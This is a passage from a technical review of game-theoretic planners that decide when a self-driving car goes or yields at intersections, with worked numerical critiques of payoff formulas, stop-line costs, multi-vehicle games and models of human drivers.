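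Both cars may freeze, but they won't both go and hit each other if they use the same β, keep the θs at 1 and agree about who arrived first. Each car takes longer to clear the intersection than to reach the other's path, so the two safety margins always add up to less than zero. For both cars to go, the first would need a margin of at least −*x* and the second a margin of at least *x*, which would add up to zero or more. This guarantee doesn't hold if one of the cars has a human driver who ignores the order of arrival.

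Ignoring the other car's choice also means the planner can assume less about other drivers. *Autonomous vehicles in mixed-autonomy traffic* (2024), a review of game-theoretic planners, criticises many of them for assuming that the driverless car knows other drivers' payoffs and that those drivers act rationally on them. With Liu and colleagues' two-car payoffs, the planner can choose the ego vehicle's action without either assumption. It reacts to the other car's position and speed, even if the driver is looking at a phone.

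To make the payoffs describe a game, an engineer would have to make the score for going depend on whether the other car also goes. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) does this for a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. Its payoffs cover safety, efficiency and traffic rules, with weights that depend on both drivers' actions. The simplest repair to Liu and colleagues' planner would be a crash penalty when both cars go. In the worked case at β = 0.2, going is worth 0.7 and yielding 0.5, so any penalty above 0.2 would make the ego vehicle's best action depend on the other driver's. As printed, the planner's formulas let another driver's choice affect the payoff only in games with three or more vehicles, through a bonus for going when a third vehicle is holding up the car whose path the ego vehicle has to cross.

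### Taking a turn needs a gap, not an emergency

A car that arrived second goes only when its safety margin is positive. At β = 0.5, a quarter of a second is enough. So the planner will take another car's turn when the way is clear, whether or not there is an emergency.

This happens because the safety score penalises waiting at an empty intersection. Suppose another driver arrived first but is moving at only 1 metre per second, 8 metres from the conflict point, and the ego vehicle needs 3 seconds to clear. The safety margin is then 5 seconds. At β = 0.5, going is worth 2.5 and yielding is worth −2.25. Waiting would not be dangerous, yet the safety score for yielding is −5. The score measures how good an opportunity the gap is, so it partly rewards getting across quickly.

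Human drivers sometimes go ahead of someone who hesitates, which can keep traffic moving. That is convenient, but it doesn't show that breaking the rule avoids harm. In Quebec, where drivers have a legal duty to go in order of arrival, going ahead would also mean breaking the law to save a few seconds.

As at the red light, the payoffs have no term for the danger of waiting. Suppose the ego vehicle arrived second, its safety margin is 0.1 seconds, and a truck will hit it from behind in four seconds if it stays. At β = 0.5, going is worth 0.05 and yielding 0.2, with or without the truck, so the ego vehicle waits. Liu and colleagues include other road users only if their paths conflict with the ego vehicle's inside the intersection, which excludes a truck that would hit it at the stop line.

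Shu and colleagues' description is therefore half right about these payoffs. In an emergency the planner can give up a turn, but it takes one only when there is a comfortable gap.

A weight that rises with the danger would help the ego vehicle give up its turn when needed. The 2024 planner by Li and colleagues, which learns by trial and error in simulation, sets its safety weight by the time-to-collision, so safety counts for more in an emergency. If Liu and colleagues' β changed in the same way, it could stay at 0.1 in ordinary traffic, where the ego vehicle would need 2.25 seconds to spare before going out of turn, and rise to 0.9 when another car failed to slow down. The ego vehicle would then give up its turn at almost any negative margin, and the engineer would no longer have to choose between a patient car and a cautious one.

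A higher weight wouldn't help a car with a truck behind it, because the weight applies to the wrong measure of danger and only makes the car more likely to wait. Li and colleagues recognise that a slow or stationary vehicle at an intersection makes a collision more likely, but their formula doesn't quite reflect this. It gives a slow car a safety score that falls with distance from the centre of the intersection, so the score is highest for a car stopped in the middle.

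### A car that has stopped

Dividing distance by speed fails when the speed is zero, and every law-abiding car must stop at an all-way stop. The filter makes the problem unavoidable because it allows "go" only after the ego vehicle has stopped completely, when *T<sub>s</sub>* is 15 metres divided by zero. If the other car is moving, the ego vehicle's time to clear is infinite and the payoff for going is infinitely bad, so it never sets off. If both cars are stopped, both times are infinite and the safety margin is undefined.

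The simulated cars did cross the intersection, so the code presumably handled a stationary car in a way the formulas omit. That method affects which car goes first. Suppose an engineer fixes only the ego vehicle's time, for example by assuming it accelerates from rest at 2.5 metres per second squared and so needs about 3.5 seconds to cover the 15 metres. The other car, standing at its line, still has an infinite *T<sub>c</sub>*, as if it would never move. The ego vehicle would therefore have an infinite safety margin and go ahead of every waiting car, whatever the order of arrival.

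The engineer could apply the same assumption to both cars. This would let the planner handle a stationary car, but it would treat a driver who is waiting like one who is setting off at that instant. If the other car is standing 8 metres from the conflict point, it would take about 2.5 seconds to get there, which gives the ego vehicle a safety margin of roughly −0.9 seconds. At β = 0.5, the ego vehicle yields even though it arrived first. If the two approaches are alike, the other car has the same margin and arrived second, so it yields too, and neither car ever moves. To set off, the ego vehicle needs a β of about 0.21 or less, and in the worked case a car with a β that low drove into the path of a car that might not stop.

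When a car is accelerating from a very low speed, dividing distance by speed overestimates its arrival time, which is dangerous. Suppose the other car arrived first and is just starting to take its turn. It is moving at 0.5 metres per second, accelerating at 2.5 metres per second squared, and is 8 metres from the conflict point. Distance over speed gives a *T<sub>c</sub>* of 16 seconds, but the car will actually arrive in 2.3 seconds. The ego vehicle, which needs 3.5 seconds from rest, would calculate a margin of 12.5 seconds, when the other car would actually arrive more than a second before the ego vehicle could. It would therefore pull out of turn into the other car's path. Replanning would soon reveal the mistake, since the other car's speed rises quickly, but by then the ego vehicle would also be moving.

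The left-turn game has the same weakness as Liu and colleagues' work, because it compares arrival times by assuming that both vehicles keep their current speeds and paths. This approximates flowing traffic fairly well, but it works poorly where the law makes everyone stop and start.

### Learning the weights

Liu and colleagues write that β and the four θs can come from the offline supervised learning method in their 2022 paper. Supervised learning fits a model to examples that include the right answer, and "offline" means this happens before the car uses the result. According to *Autonomous vehicles in mixed-autonomy traffic*, the parameters in that framework depend on the other driver's style. Li and colleagues (2024) mention a neural network that does the tuning. The planner can therefore use different constants for timid and pushy drivers.

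With the θs free to vary, the condition for going becomes:

*T<sub>c</sub>* ≥ *mT<sub>s</sub>* − δ if the ego vehicle arrived first

*T<sub>c</sub>* ≥ *mT<sub>s</sub>* + δ if it arrived second

Here *m* = (θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>3</sub>θ<sub>4</sub>) / (θ<sub>3</sub> + θ<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>2</sub>) and δ = (1 − β) / 2β(θ<sub>3</sub> + θ<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>2</sub>). *m* sets how cautious the car is in general, and δ, measured in seconds, sets how much the order of arrival matters. When every θ is 1, *m* is also 1, which leaves no spare time for errors in either estimate.

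Learning could correct this. Raising θ<sub>4</sub> from 1 to 2 and leaving the others unchanged makes *m* 1.5. In the worked case at β = 0.2, the ego vehicle would then go only if the other car was at least 3.5 seconds away, so it would yield. If the ego vehicle had arrived second, the other car would have to be at least 5.5 seconds away. The ego vehicle becomes more careful in both situations, which changing β alone can't achieve.

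Changing β for an aggressive driver could backfire. Suppose the network raises β from 0.2 to 0.5 for such a driver, with the θs at 1. In the worked case, the ego vehicle now yields, as it should. But the margin it needs to go out of turn drops from 1 second to 0.25 seconds, so it is also more likely to cut in front of the driver who is least likely to brake.

The five constants affect a two-car decision only through *m* and δ, so very different values can produce the same behavior. With β = 0.2 and both θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>3</sub> at 4, the car behaves as it does with β = 0.5 and every θ at 1. An inspector who learned that a manufacturer had set the weight on safety to 0.2 couldn't tell how the car drives without the other four numbers. For the same reason, recorded decisions to go or yield in two-car encounters can't determine β on their own. If the constants were learned mostly from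 examples of ordinary driving, they would mainly reflect how people handle ordinary gaps, with little evidence from the few seconds before a crash.

### What the safety check can repair

The third level protects against a bad result from the game. Liu and colleagues don't specify in their summary how this level tests for safety, but a natural version would reject "go" whenever the safety margin is negative. In the worked case at β = 0.2, the game's solution would be "go", and this check would replace it with "yield".

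With the θs at 1, such a check would determine every decision in which the ego vehicle arrived first. The game lets that car go at zero margin or slightly below, so the check is always stricter and the weight β has no effect. β would matter only when the ego vehicle arrived second. The game would then trade order against safety only when the car takes a turn in a comfortable gap, and the check alone would determine what the car does in emergencies.

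A stricter check could make the order of arrival irrelevant, so engineers need to tune the weight β and the check together. Suppose the check requires 1 second to spare and β is 0.5. The game would let the ego vehicle go at −0.25 seconds if it arrived first and at 0.25 seconds if it arrived second, but the check blocks it below 1 second in both cases, so it goes at the same gap regardless of whose turn it is. For the order to matter, β would have to be below 0.2, so that a car that arrived second has to wait for a larger gap than the check requires.

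Some failures get past the check because they don't look unsafe. The check tests for danger, not legality, so it allows taking a turn in a wide gap even when that is illegal. If it relies on the same distance-over-speed estimates as the game, it would also allow pulling out in front of the car that has just begun to move, because both levels would use the same false margin of 12.5 seconds.

Since its only backup is to yield, the check can't help a car with a truck behind it, or two cars that are each waiting for the other. It can also put a car that is already crossing in more danger. At 5 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre from the other car's path when the check rejects "go", it will stop in that path, whereas continuing might have taken it clear. To avoid this, the check would have to compare the dangers of stopping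 and continuing, and choose the safer option.

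## Right of way built into how each road user is modelled

Liu and colleagues' planner can only go or yield, while Shu and colleagues' planner chooses acceleration and steering continuously and models every other road user as doing the same. Mathematicians call this kind of model a differential game.

Liu and colleagues penalise crossing out of turn. Shu and colleagues instead convert each road user's right of way into a number before the game starts, and this number changes how readily the model has that road user speed up, slow down or steer.

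### From right of way to a number

The planner first filters out road users who are unlikely to matter. Shu (2024), in *Dynamic Decision-Making Framework for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments with Strong Interactions*, compares the filter to human attention because it keeps the road users with a higher risk of collision. The filter also saves a lot of computation. The computation in the planner's method grows with the cube of the number of players and with the cube of the number of quantities that describe the scene. Each player adds four or five of those quantities, such as position, heading and speed, so doubling the number of players multiplies the computation by about 64.

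The planner then gives each remaining road user an absolute, relative or neutral right of way, and converts it into a behaviour parameter, γ, between −1 and 1. Absolute high priority is 1, absolute low priority is −1, and neutral is 0. For relative priority, the formula is:

γ = ±(*N* − ⌈*d*/*ℓ*⌉ + 1) / 20

The sign is plus for high priority and minus for low. *N* is the number of sections the planner divides each approach road into, *d* is the distance to the stop line, *ℓ* is the length of a section, and the brackets mean rounding up. There are at most five sections, so relative priority stays between −0.25 and 0.25.

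The worked examples in the paper don't match this formula. With two sections, the formula gives a high-priority car 0.1 in the section nearest the line and a low-priority car −0.05 in the section behind it. The examples give them 0.05 and −0.1 instead. Under the formula, a low-priority car's value falls further below zero as the car approaches the intersection, whereas in the examples it rises back towards zero, which is also what the accompanying text describes.

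### Four costs and a stop line

Each modelled road user tries to minimise a total cost with four parts:

*g* = *K<sub>s</sub>R<sub>s</sub>* + *K<sub>e</sub>R<sub>e</sub>* + *K<sub>c</sub>R<sub>c</sub>* + *K<sub>r</sub>R<sub>r</sub>*

The safety cost, *R<sub>s</sub>*, is large for anyone who leaves the road, exceeds the speed limit or comes within a minimum distance of another road user. The efficiency cost, *R<sub>e</sub>*, is a mild penalty for departing from a normal speed or the current path, and the comfort cost, *R<sub>c</sub>*, is a slight penalty for accelerating or steering. *R<sub>r</sub>* is the cost of breaking traffic rules, and the *K*s are weights. The researchers took values such as the minimum distance from recordings of real traffic they studied for an earlier planner, described in *Human Inspired Autonomous Intersection Handling Using Game Theory*.

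Since the speed limit belongs to the safety cost and the order of crossing has no cost, the rule cost covers only stopping at a stop sign or red light. If *L* is the length of the planned path along the lane and *D* is the distance to the stop line, the printed formula is:

*R<sub>r</sub>* = 0 if *L* ≥ *D*

*R<sub>r</sub>* = (*L* − *D*)<sup>2</sup> if *L* < *D*

The formula's stated purpose is to make the vehicle stop fully before the line, but it penalises only plans that end short of the line. If the line is 10 metres ahead, a plan to travel 6 metres receives a penalty of 16, while a plan to drive 20 metres, straight through the stop sign, receives no penalty.

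The two conditions may be the wrong way round. Swapping them would give the 6-metre plan a cost of 0 and the 20-metre plan a cost of 100. Alternatively, the formula may be meant to bring the car up to the line, while a different penalty keeps it from crossing. The planner heavily penalises any path that leaves the drivable space, and the lane centre line in the formula runs only as far as the stop line. If the drivable space also ends there, crossing the line would incur that penalty.

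Under either reading, the penalty depends on distance, whereas the law requires a complete stop. The formula includes neither the car's speed nor whether it has already stopped, so another part of the software has to remove the penalty when the car is allowed to go.

### Why low priority has the larger effect

The behaviour parameter rescales these costs through a function called *h*:

*h*(γ) = 1 − 10γ if −0.25 ≤ γ < 0

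*h*(γ) = 1 − 1.3γ if 0 ≤ γ ≤ 0.25

The planner multiplies the costs of accelerating and steering by *h* and divides the costs that depend on position and speed by *h*. Multiplying all of a driver's costs by the same number wouldn't change the driver's choices, so only the ratio of the first group to the second matters, and the planner multiplies that ratio by *h*<sup>2</sup>.

For a car with γ = 0.05, *h* is 1 − 0.065 = 0.935, which lowers the penalty for changing speed by about 13 percent relative to the other penalties. For a car with γ = −0.1, *h* is 1 + 1 = 2, which makes the penalty for changing speed four times as large.

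As a simplified example, suppose a driver would accelerate at 2 metres per second squared if effort were not penalised, and a neutral driver gives equal weight to effort and to missing that target. The best acceleration is then 2/(1 + *h*<sup>2</sup>).

| γ | *h* | Relative cost of changing speed | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.46 | 1.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.935 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
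| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| −0.25 | 3.5 | 12.25 | 0.15 |

The highest relative priority makes this driver accelerate about a third harder than a neutral driver, while the lowest cuts the acceleration by 85 percent. The imbalance comes from the two slopes in the formula, 10 on the negative side and 1.3 on the positive side. Shu and colleagues allow engineers to change them, but a slope of 10 on the positive side would make *h* negative for any γ above 0.1, and the model would then reward violent acceleration and steering.

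For the same reason, the formula can't simply be extended to absolute priority, where γ = 1 and the positive branch would give *h* = −0.3. Absolute priority instead affects the planner's starting guess about how people will move and, for vehicles that must stop, adds the stop-line penalty.

A passive car doesn't always give way. A stationary car with low priority tends to stay where it is, which lets others through, but if the car is already moving, low priority also increases the penalty for braking. The safety penalty depends on where everyone is, so dividing it by *h* makes danger count for less as well.

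Suppose a car in the simplified example needs to brake at 6 metres per second squared to remove a danger. If danger and effort have equal weight, a neutral driver brakes at 3 and a driver with γ = −0.1 brakes at 1.2. If danger has a hundred times the weight of effort, they brake at about 5.9 and 5.8. Priority therefore affects behaviour strongly when the danger is mild and hardly at all when it is severe, provided engineers set the safety weight high enough. An emergency can then override priority without a special rule.

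### Solving the game in time

Solving such a game exactly takes too long for a car in traffic, because the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Shu and colleagues build on an approximation from *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019). The method starts with a guess about how everyone will steer and accelerate over the next few seconds, and calculates the resulting paths. Close to those paths, it treats motion as linear, meaning a small change in steering or acceleration has a proportional effect, and treats each cost as quadratic, like a bowl with one lowest point.

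A game with linear motion and quadratic costs has a known direct solution. The planner finds that game's Nash equilibrium, moves the guessed paths a little towards it, and repeats the process from the new paths until they stop changing. The steps have to be small because the approximation is accurate only near the current paths. When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues moved all the way to each new solution, the paths often failed to settle.

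The paths are not guaranteed to settle. Even when they do, they might not be an equilibrium of the original game, because each player's choice is the best one only in the simplified game. That game leaves out some of the ways one player's controls affect another's costs.

The planner's solution also depends on its initial guess. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people trying to swap places in a narrow hallway, using 500 random initial guesses. Almost all the solutions fell into three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. Six runs didn't settle on a solution and had to be replaced. In another five, people came within half a metre of each other, although their objectives penalised any gap below one metre.

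The initial guess can therefore influence who goes first at an intersection, by helping to select between equilibria like the two in the go/yield table. Shu and colleagues base their guess on right of way. It sets each vehicle's acceleration for the first five time steps to its γ, in metres per second squared, so a car with a γ of −0.05 begins by slowing very slightly. They introduced this to save computing time, but it may also make the solution more likely to follow the lawful order.

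This method calculates future positions from speed and acceleration, so it can model a car pulling away from a stop line. Liu and colleagues' formulas divide distance by speed, which gives a stopped car an infinite arrival time.

### What the tests covered

Shu and colleagues simulated an uncontrolled intersection where a self-driving car met a human-driven car and two pedestrians. The two cars had equal right of way, and the pedestrians had absolute priority. Other simulations added yield signs and stop signs. They report that the self-driving car followed the traffic rules and made safe decisions in real time.

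The planner ran at ten steps a second and spent under 30 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond step computing. That leaves time for other software and for scenes that take longer to solve. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues needed up to 50 milliseconds for a small robot avoiding two people, but the computers and scenes were different, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

The researchers used their own earlier planner as the baseline. It classes other drivers as aggressive, neutral or conservative based on how they drive, while the newer planner also uses right of way, which it takes from the traffic rules. The comparison can show what right of way adds to the group's method, but not whether building priority into the model works better than Liu and colleagues' method of penalising violations.

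The road test at a two-way stop used the WATonoBus, a driverless shuttle that carries up to ten passengers. The University of Waterloo's *WATonoBus gets green light to offer shuttle service* (2023) describes its weekday service on a 2.7-kilometre campus route, which Ontario's transport ministry had approved. Since the shuttle stopped at the sign, its software must have had a working stop rule, despite the error in the printed formula.

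The shuttle's years of passenger service provide little evidence about the game, however. *WATonoBus* (Bhatt, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes service software that uses a finite-state machine, a set of driving modes with fixed conditions for switching between them. At an all-way stop, the software records the order of arrival and yields accordingly. It has a separate emergency mode, and its fallback in an emergency is to stop.

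The shuttle is also slow. Bhatt and colleagues give its target speed as 20 kilometres per hour. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop it from that speed in about 5 metres, so it will rarely need to break a rule to avoid something in front of it. None of the tests, simulated or real, required the ego vehicle to break a traffic rule to avoid a crash.

### When another driver breaks the rule

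Because the planner assigns priority before it solves the game, a driver's decision to ignore the rules doesn't directly change that driver's priority. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at its line at an all-way stop, and another car is approaching at 12 metres per second, 30 metres from its own line. The ego vehicle is closer to its line, so it gets neutral priority and the other car gets absolute low priority. In the planner's initial guess, the other car slows down, and the rule cost is supposed to make it stop.

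If the driver doesn't brake, the planner corrects its prediction only as new positions and speeds arrive. At 30 metres from the line, the car could stop in time by braking at 2.4 metres per second squared. One second later it would need 4, and after two seconds it would need 12, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. The car's priority stays absolute low throughout because the ego vehicle is still closer to its own line. The violation affects the decision only because the shrinking distance raises the safety cost and the comfort cost makes very hard braking a less likely prediction.

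Replanning can work well when there is enough room. In the robot experiment, the robot replanned every quarter of a second, and when one person turned sharply without warning, it changed course and kept its distance. But the people in that experiment were walking, and a car at 12 metres per second travels 3 metres between replans at that rate.

A planner can instead base priority on how people actually drive. *GamePlan*, a planner for intersections, roundabouts and merging, gives higher priority to drivers who seem aggressive or impatient and lower priority to patient ones. It would be more likely to let the speeding car go first, which is the safer choice here, but it also rewards drivers for pushing in. Basing priority on the law avoids that, but makes the planner slower to recognise a driver who is breaking the law.

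A truck approaching from behind raises a similar problem. Shu and colleagues' planner has an advantage over Liu and colleagues' because its safety cost covers distance to any road user in the game. If the filter keeps the truck in the game, the cost of staying at the line rises as the truck gets closer, and moving forward could become the lowest-cost plan even if it means crossing the line. This depends on the safety and rule weights and on whether the path ahead is clear.

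The model also assumes that the truck driver wants to avoid a collision, so it tends to predict that the truck will brake. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge that the same assumption can make their robot less cautious than one with an ordinary planner. The self-driving car might therefore wait until new data shows that the truck isn't slowing. In the earlier red-light example, waiting one second was enough to cause a collision that the car could otherwise have escaped.

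If the ego vehicle escaped by taking another car's turn, the planner's costs would include the danger, the discomfort and any penalty at the stop line, but nothing for going out of turn. An engineer who wanted to know whether the planner had broken the crossing order for safety would have to reconstruct that order separately.

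## What happens when several road users interact or do not act as predicted

At a busy intersection, what each pedestrian, cyclist and car does affects what the others can safely do. If each of *N* road users can either go or yield, a game that includes all of them has 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible outcomes, so each extra road user doubles the number of outcomes.

| Players | Outcomes in one full game | Outcomes in separate two-player games |
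|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 36 |
| 26 | 67,108,864 | 100 |

With a third action, such as creeping forward, the 26-player game would have about 2.5 trillion outcomes.

The last column shows why many engineers prefer pairwise games. The ego vehicle plays a separate two-player game against every other road user and takes the most cautious result, so it yields if any game results in "yield". If each game independently had an 80 percent chance of resulting in "go", the ego vehicle would go 80 percent of the time against one car but only 33 percent against five.

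Pairwise games also leave out how the other road users affect each other. The car that the ego vehicle is waiting for may be waiting for a pedestrian, and no two-player game includes all three. Liu and colleagues warn that if every driverless car plays pairwise games, they may all yield to each other and freeze.

### Choosing the players

In the 2025 extension of their framework, Liu and colleagues keep a joint game but limit which road users it includes. The planner builds an interaction graph, which shows whose paths cross. The first level contains everyone whose path crosses the ego vehicle's inside the intersection, the second contains everyone whose path crosses a first-level path, and so on. The planner includes as many levels as its computer can handle in the time available. In one crowded scene, this reduces the number of players from 26 to four, which reduces the number of possible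 outcomes from 67 million to 16.

The planner can also split the game when two first-level cars have no neighbours in common. The ego vehicle then plays a separate game with each and takes the more cautious answer. This turns one six-player game with 64 outcomes into three smaller games with 20 outcomes in total.

To reduce the number of players further, the planner groups road users on parallel paths, such as people on the same crosswalk, and lets one represent the group. It picks the person whose arrival time is closest to the ego vehicle's, who may not be the person most at risk. For example, suppose the ego vehicle will reach a crosswalk in 2 seconds and clear it in 2.3 seconds. One pedestrian will enter its path in 2.4 seconds and another in 1.5 seconds. The planner picks the first pedestrian, whose arrival time is closer to the vehicle's and whose safety margin is 0.1 seconds. The second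 pedestrian's margin is −0.8 seconds, and the vehicle would arrive half a second after that person stepped in front of it. Choosing the pedestrian with the smallest safety margin would avoid this mistake.

Liu and colleagues compared the joint game with pairwise games in a simulation with three vehicles. The ego vehicle had to cross the path of car A, which had arrived before it. Car B had arrived before car A and was holding it up. In the joint game, the ego vehicle crossed while car A waited for car B. In the pairwise games, the ego vehicle waited for car A even though car A was not moving.

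The joint game is more efficient here because the ego vehicle takes car A's turn. Nobody loses time, but the ego vehicle goes out of order without an emergency. It does so because, when the planner expects another car to block car A, it adds a bonus, *R*, to the safety score for going. With equal weight on safety and order, and the other constants at 1, the bonus lowers the safety margin the ego vehicle needs from 0.25 seconds to 0.25 − *R*/2 seconds. A bonus of 2 would let it go with a margin of −0.75 seconds, relying on car B to keep car A out of its way. If car B's driver hesitates and waves car A through, the ego vehicle will be in car A's path.

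Liu and colleagues also simulated busier intersections. In a six-vehicle run, another car suddenly sped up as the ego vehicle was about to cross in front of it, and the ego vehicle stopped in time. In runs with nine or ten vehicles, the planner made its decisions in under 10 milliseconds. That is fast enough for driving, but it is weak evidence that the graph helps, since even the full ten-player game has only 1,024 outcomes. The 26-player scene would be a better test, but they use it only to count players. They also describe selected scenes instead of measuring crash rates over many random ones.

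The safety proof assumes payoffs that already make the equilibrium safe. It also assumes that only first-level road users can hit the ego vehicle, so leaving out more distant ones can't cause a crash. This requires the planner to know everyone's path. For example, a car signalling a right turn may be outside the first level until it drives straight on.

### If every car followed the same protocol

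*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) presents a protocol for all the cars on the road instead of a planner for one. At each time step, cars choose their actions in turn, starting with those furthest ahead. No car may take an action that would cause a collision or leave any car, including itself, unable to brake safely to a stop.

The safety proof works by induction. If every car can stop safely now, the protocol ensures that every car can still stop safely at the next step, and therefore at every step after that. This rules out collisions, however heavy the traffic.

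When a lane change conflicts with another car's plans, the car that has gone the most steps without making progress gets priority, and ID numbers break ties. Like first-come-first-go, this favours the car that has waited longest.

Cars could also avoid collisions by never moving, so Cai and colleagues separately prove that every car eventually reaches its destination. This proof holds only in sparse traffic, because cars on a full loop of road can all get stuck waiting for the space in front. The whole network must have fewer than *M* − 1 cars, where *M* is the number of spaces in the smallest loop, not counting intersections. If that loop has 20 spaces, the proof covers at most 18 cars in the network.

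The proof's limit on the number of cars is conservative. The researchers ran 100 simulations on each of three maps with more cars than this limit and saw no collisions or deadlocks. Within the 250 time steps, 77, 36 and 43 percent of the cars on the three maps reached their destinations, though new cars entered throughout.

Both proofs assume that every car follows the protocol, knows what its neighbours intend to do and communicates without errors. They also assume traffic lights at every intersection and leave out pedestrians and cyclists. The induction fails if even one driver is looking at a phone. It also fails if a truck does not brake behind a waiting car, because stopping is always safe in the protocol only if the vehicle behind keeps its distance. The guarantee therefore holds only under conditions that rule out the emergencies discussed here.

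### Breaking a deadlock

Li and colleagues' 2019 model covers intersections without signs or signals. Each pair of cars plays a leader-follower game, and each car chooses the action with the best worst-case result across its pairs. The computing time per car grows only in proportion to the number of cars. Li and colleagues measured how often the method failed and did not try to prove that it couldn't fail.

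This is still a pairwise method, so it can deadlock. When all the conflicting cars have stopped and none chooses to move, each edges forward with a set probability, as human drivers often do. If four cars are stuck and the probability is 0.25 per step, there is a 42 percent chance that exactly one car moves and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. At a probability of 0.1, those chances fall to 29 and 5 percent, but no car moves in 66 percent of steps.

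Li and colleagues ran 100 random simulations for each combination of intersection type and number of cars. At three-way and four-way intersections, two or four cars always got through safely, and over 90 percent of runs succeeded with as many as ten cars. At five-way intersections, success fell to 84 percent with ten cars. With six cars at a four-way intersection, 3 percent of runs failed, while almost half failed with the earlier stop-or-go game.

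In the simulations, most collisions happened because two or more stuck cars had edged forward at the same time to break a deadlock. People avoid some of these collisions through eye contact and gestures, which the model does not include.

### How people choose

A planner also has to predict human drivers, who don't calculate equilibria. One approach, level-*k* reasoning, assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. In the version that Li and colleagues tested against their own model, a level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles and tends to drive on. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level-0, and so yields. A level-2 driver expects others to yield, and so goes. Two level-1 drivers will therefore wait for each other, and two level-2 drivers will crash, because each responds sensibly to a wrong belief about the other.

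Another approach, quantal choice, assumes that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. The probability that a driver chooses action *a* is:

*P*(*a*) = *e*<sup>λ*u*(*a*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *e*<sup>λ*u*(*b*)</sup>

Here *u* is the driver's payoff, and the sum covers every available action *b*. The precision λ measures how reliably the driver picks the better action. The driver chooses at random when λ = 0, and the choice approaches the best response as λ grows.

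Suppose the ego vehicle goes in the original go/yield game, where the other driver then gets −10 for going and 1 for yielding. A driver with λ = 0.5 goes by mistake 0.4 percent of the time, and one with λ = 0.1 does so 25 percent of the time. Going is therefore worth 2.95 on average to the ego vehicle against the first driver and −0.25 against the second. If the ego vehicle yields, the other driver gets 3 for going and 0 for waiting, so the first driver goes 82 percent of the time and the second 57 percent. The ego vehicle gets 1 when the other driver goes and 0 when both wait, so yielding is worth 0.82 on average against the first driver and 0.57 against the second. The ego vehicle should therefore go when it faces the first driver and yield when it faces the second.

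This formula fits misjudged gaps better than it fits distraction. It makes a mistake less likely as the consequences get worse, but a driver who hasn't seen the stop sign is just as likely to run it when a crash would be fatal. A planner that relies on quantal choice alone could therefore assign the lowest probability to the other driver's mistake when the resulting crash would be most severe.

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compared 25 models of this kind with drone recordings of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy intersection with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada. The best-fitting model was a Nash equilibrium with quantal errors, in which drivers usually choose the equilibrium manoeuvre and stray from it more often when another manoeuvre is nearly as good for them.

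That result depended on how many possible movements the model considered. The model fit best when it included both a typical path for each car and the extremes of what the car might do. When it included only the typical path, it predicted new data worse than any of the other models.

The driving situation also affected the fit more than the choice of model did. For drivers who accelerated or braked hard, a simpler model fit better on average. In that model, a driver picks the action with the best possible outcome and counts on everyone else to make that outcome happen. Equilibrium reasoning may therefore be a poor description of the drivers who matter most in an emergency. However, the recordings are of ordinary midday traffic, so they can't establish how people behave in the last seconds before a crash.

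A model that predicts people well may still work poorly for planning. In *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian with the right of way began to cross. The arguably ideal result, in which the pedestrian kept walking and the car waited, occurred in about 30 percent of games under a quantal level-*k* model and fewer than 10 percent under a model based on Nash equilibrium. Under both models, the car and the pedestrian often waited for each other.

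The same researchers distinguish between giving up the right of way permanently and taking it back if the other road user keeps waiting. The second suits emergencies better, because if the ego vehicle gives up its turn to a car that then manages to stop, one of them still has to go first.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* builds quantal errors into the planner. The researchers fitted their model to 819 moments of conflict from drone footage of two intersections in Florida, and it correctly predicted 78 to 79 percent of drivers' acceleration choices in data not used for fitting. They then ran 1,000 simulated left turns with three versions of the model.

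| Version | Collisions | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal errors, learned parameters | 19 | 9.11 s |
| Quantal errors, starting parameters | 15 | 9.17 s |
| Nash equilibrium | 23 | 10.20 s |

Differences this small in the number of collisions could easily be chance. The time saving is clearer, but almost all of it came from allowing errors, not from learning the parameters. Some may also come from leaving smaller gaps. In one example, the second car reached the conflict point 1.16 seconds after the first had left, compared with 4.69 seconds under the Nash version. Both simulated drivers used the same model, so the runs don't show how a car with this planner would interact with real people.

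### The game of chicken

The go/yield game is a form of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who knows that the ego vehicle always yields has a best response of always going, which gives a payoff of 3 instead of 0.

Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* argues that pedestrians could cross "with impunity" in front of self-driving cars if the cars had room to brake. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and Markkula, 2018) also raises concerns about cars that stop whenever someone obstructs them. People already adjust to the drivers around them. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome crossing calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate, because they know how local drivers behave.

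In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) modelled two road users who approach the same point and repeatedly choose between a faster and a slower speed. They found that when position is the only signal of intent, each road user must accept some chance of a crash, because if one never did, the other could take priority every time.

The worse a crash is, the smaller that chance needs to be. With the payoffs in the original table, the ego vehicle would have to go in 3 of every 14 encounters before the other driver gained nothing by going. If a crash scored −1,000 instead of −10, 3 in 1,004 would be enough, or about 0.3 percent. If both drivers went at that rate, they would crash about once in 112,000 encounters. A fleet with a million such encounters a day would then have about nine crashes daily, which its planner would have accepted in order to deter other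 drivers from going.

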